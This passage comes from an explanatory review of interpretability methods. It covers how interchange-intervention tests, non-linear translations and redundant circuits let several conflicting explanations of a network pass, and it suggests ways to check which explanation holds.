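Redundancy can make this test misleading as well. Suppose the network stores a + b in two components and outputs their average plus c. Replacing 3 with 9 in one component gives (9 + 3)/2 + 3 = 9, which matches neither algorithm. Replacing it in both gives 12. The researcher has to treat the two components as one variable, but may not know that both store a + b.

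### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation can pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or perfectly. They found several circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error, and several consistent interpretations of a single circuit. Two different algorithms also had an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, each in more than one place in the network.

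Scientists often accept several explanations of the same thing when each answers a different question or leaves out different details. Méloux and colleagues held both the question and the kind of simplification fixed, so the explanations they found do conflict.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) identify a more general problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Researchers who patch directions instead of neurons transform a layer's activity into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and transform back. They usually allow only linear transformations. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched with any algorithm if any reversible transformation is allowed.

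Roughly, this happens because a flexible enough translation can carry out the algorithm itself, so the network only has to keep the sentences distinct. Suppose an untrained layer responds to every sentence with a different pattern of activity. The translation can identify the sentence from its pattern, calculate the algorithm's variable, and choose a new pattern that leads to the required answer. In their experiments, language models with random weights reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on the indirect object task. The smallest trained Pythia models could also be matched to the algorithm, although they can't do the task.

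Sutter and colleagues note that restricting researchers to linear translations removes the problem. However, a linear translation will miss any information a network stores nonlinearly, and there is evidence that some networks store information this way. They see no principled way to balance the accuracy of a match against the complexity of the translation. In their results, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match as training went on. This suggests that a researcher could check a match by running the same search on an untrained copy of the network, and trust the match only if the copy can't equal it.

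Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in larger models. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a list of random words. They drew the words from four bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed set, and extracted three circuits per model for each band and for the mixed set. Circuits from different bands shared fewer connections than circuits from the same band, but this may not mean that a model handles rare and common words differently. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Connections found for only one band, when added to a shared core, raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others.

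They concluded that these were different circuits for one mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six networks where ablations had already shown that different components handled the two rules, the tests found differences in both structure and function. The word-copying tests could still have missed a band-specific advantage of one or two percentage points, or a difference at particular positions in the list.

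Redundancy probably explains much of this variety, as Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest, because a small change in the prompts can determine which of two interchangeable routes greedy pruning keeps. They recommend extracting a circuit several times, keeping the connections that most runs select, and testing each circuit on data from the other conditions. This is a good way to find the stable part of a circuit, but keeping only the connections that most runs select can discard interchangeable routes that the model uses.

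Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who only want to predict or control a model can accept any explanation that lets them do so, while those who want a single explanation can adopt stricter criteria or require it to pass several kinds of test. The first option is reasonable, since finding a second circuit that works alone doesn't refute the claim that the first one does, only the claim that either is the only circuit for the task.

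A researcher can also use rival explanations to choose which joint tests to run. Suppose one extraction gives a circuit with head A, and another gives the same circuit with head B instead. If the model relies on A alone, ablating A should break the behaviour, and likewise for B. If the behaviour survives each single ablation but breaks when both heads are ablated together, the heads are redundant. Testing this takes three runs, however many other heads the model has.
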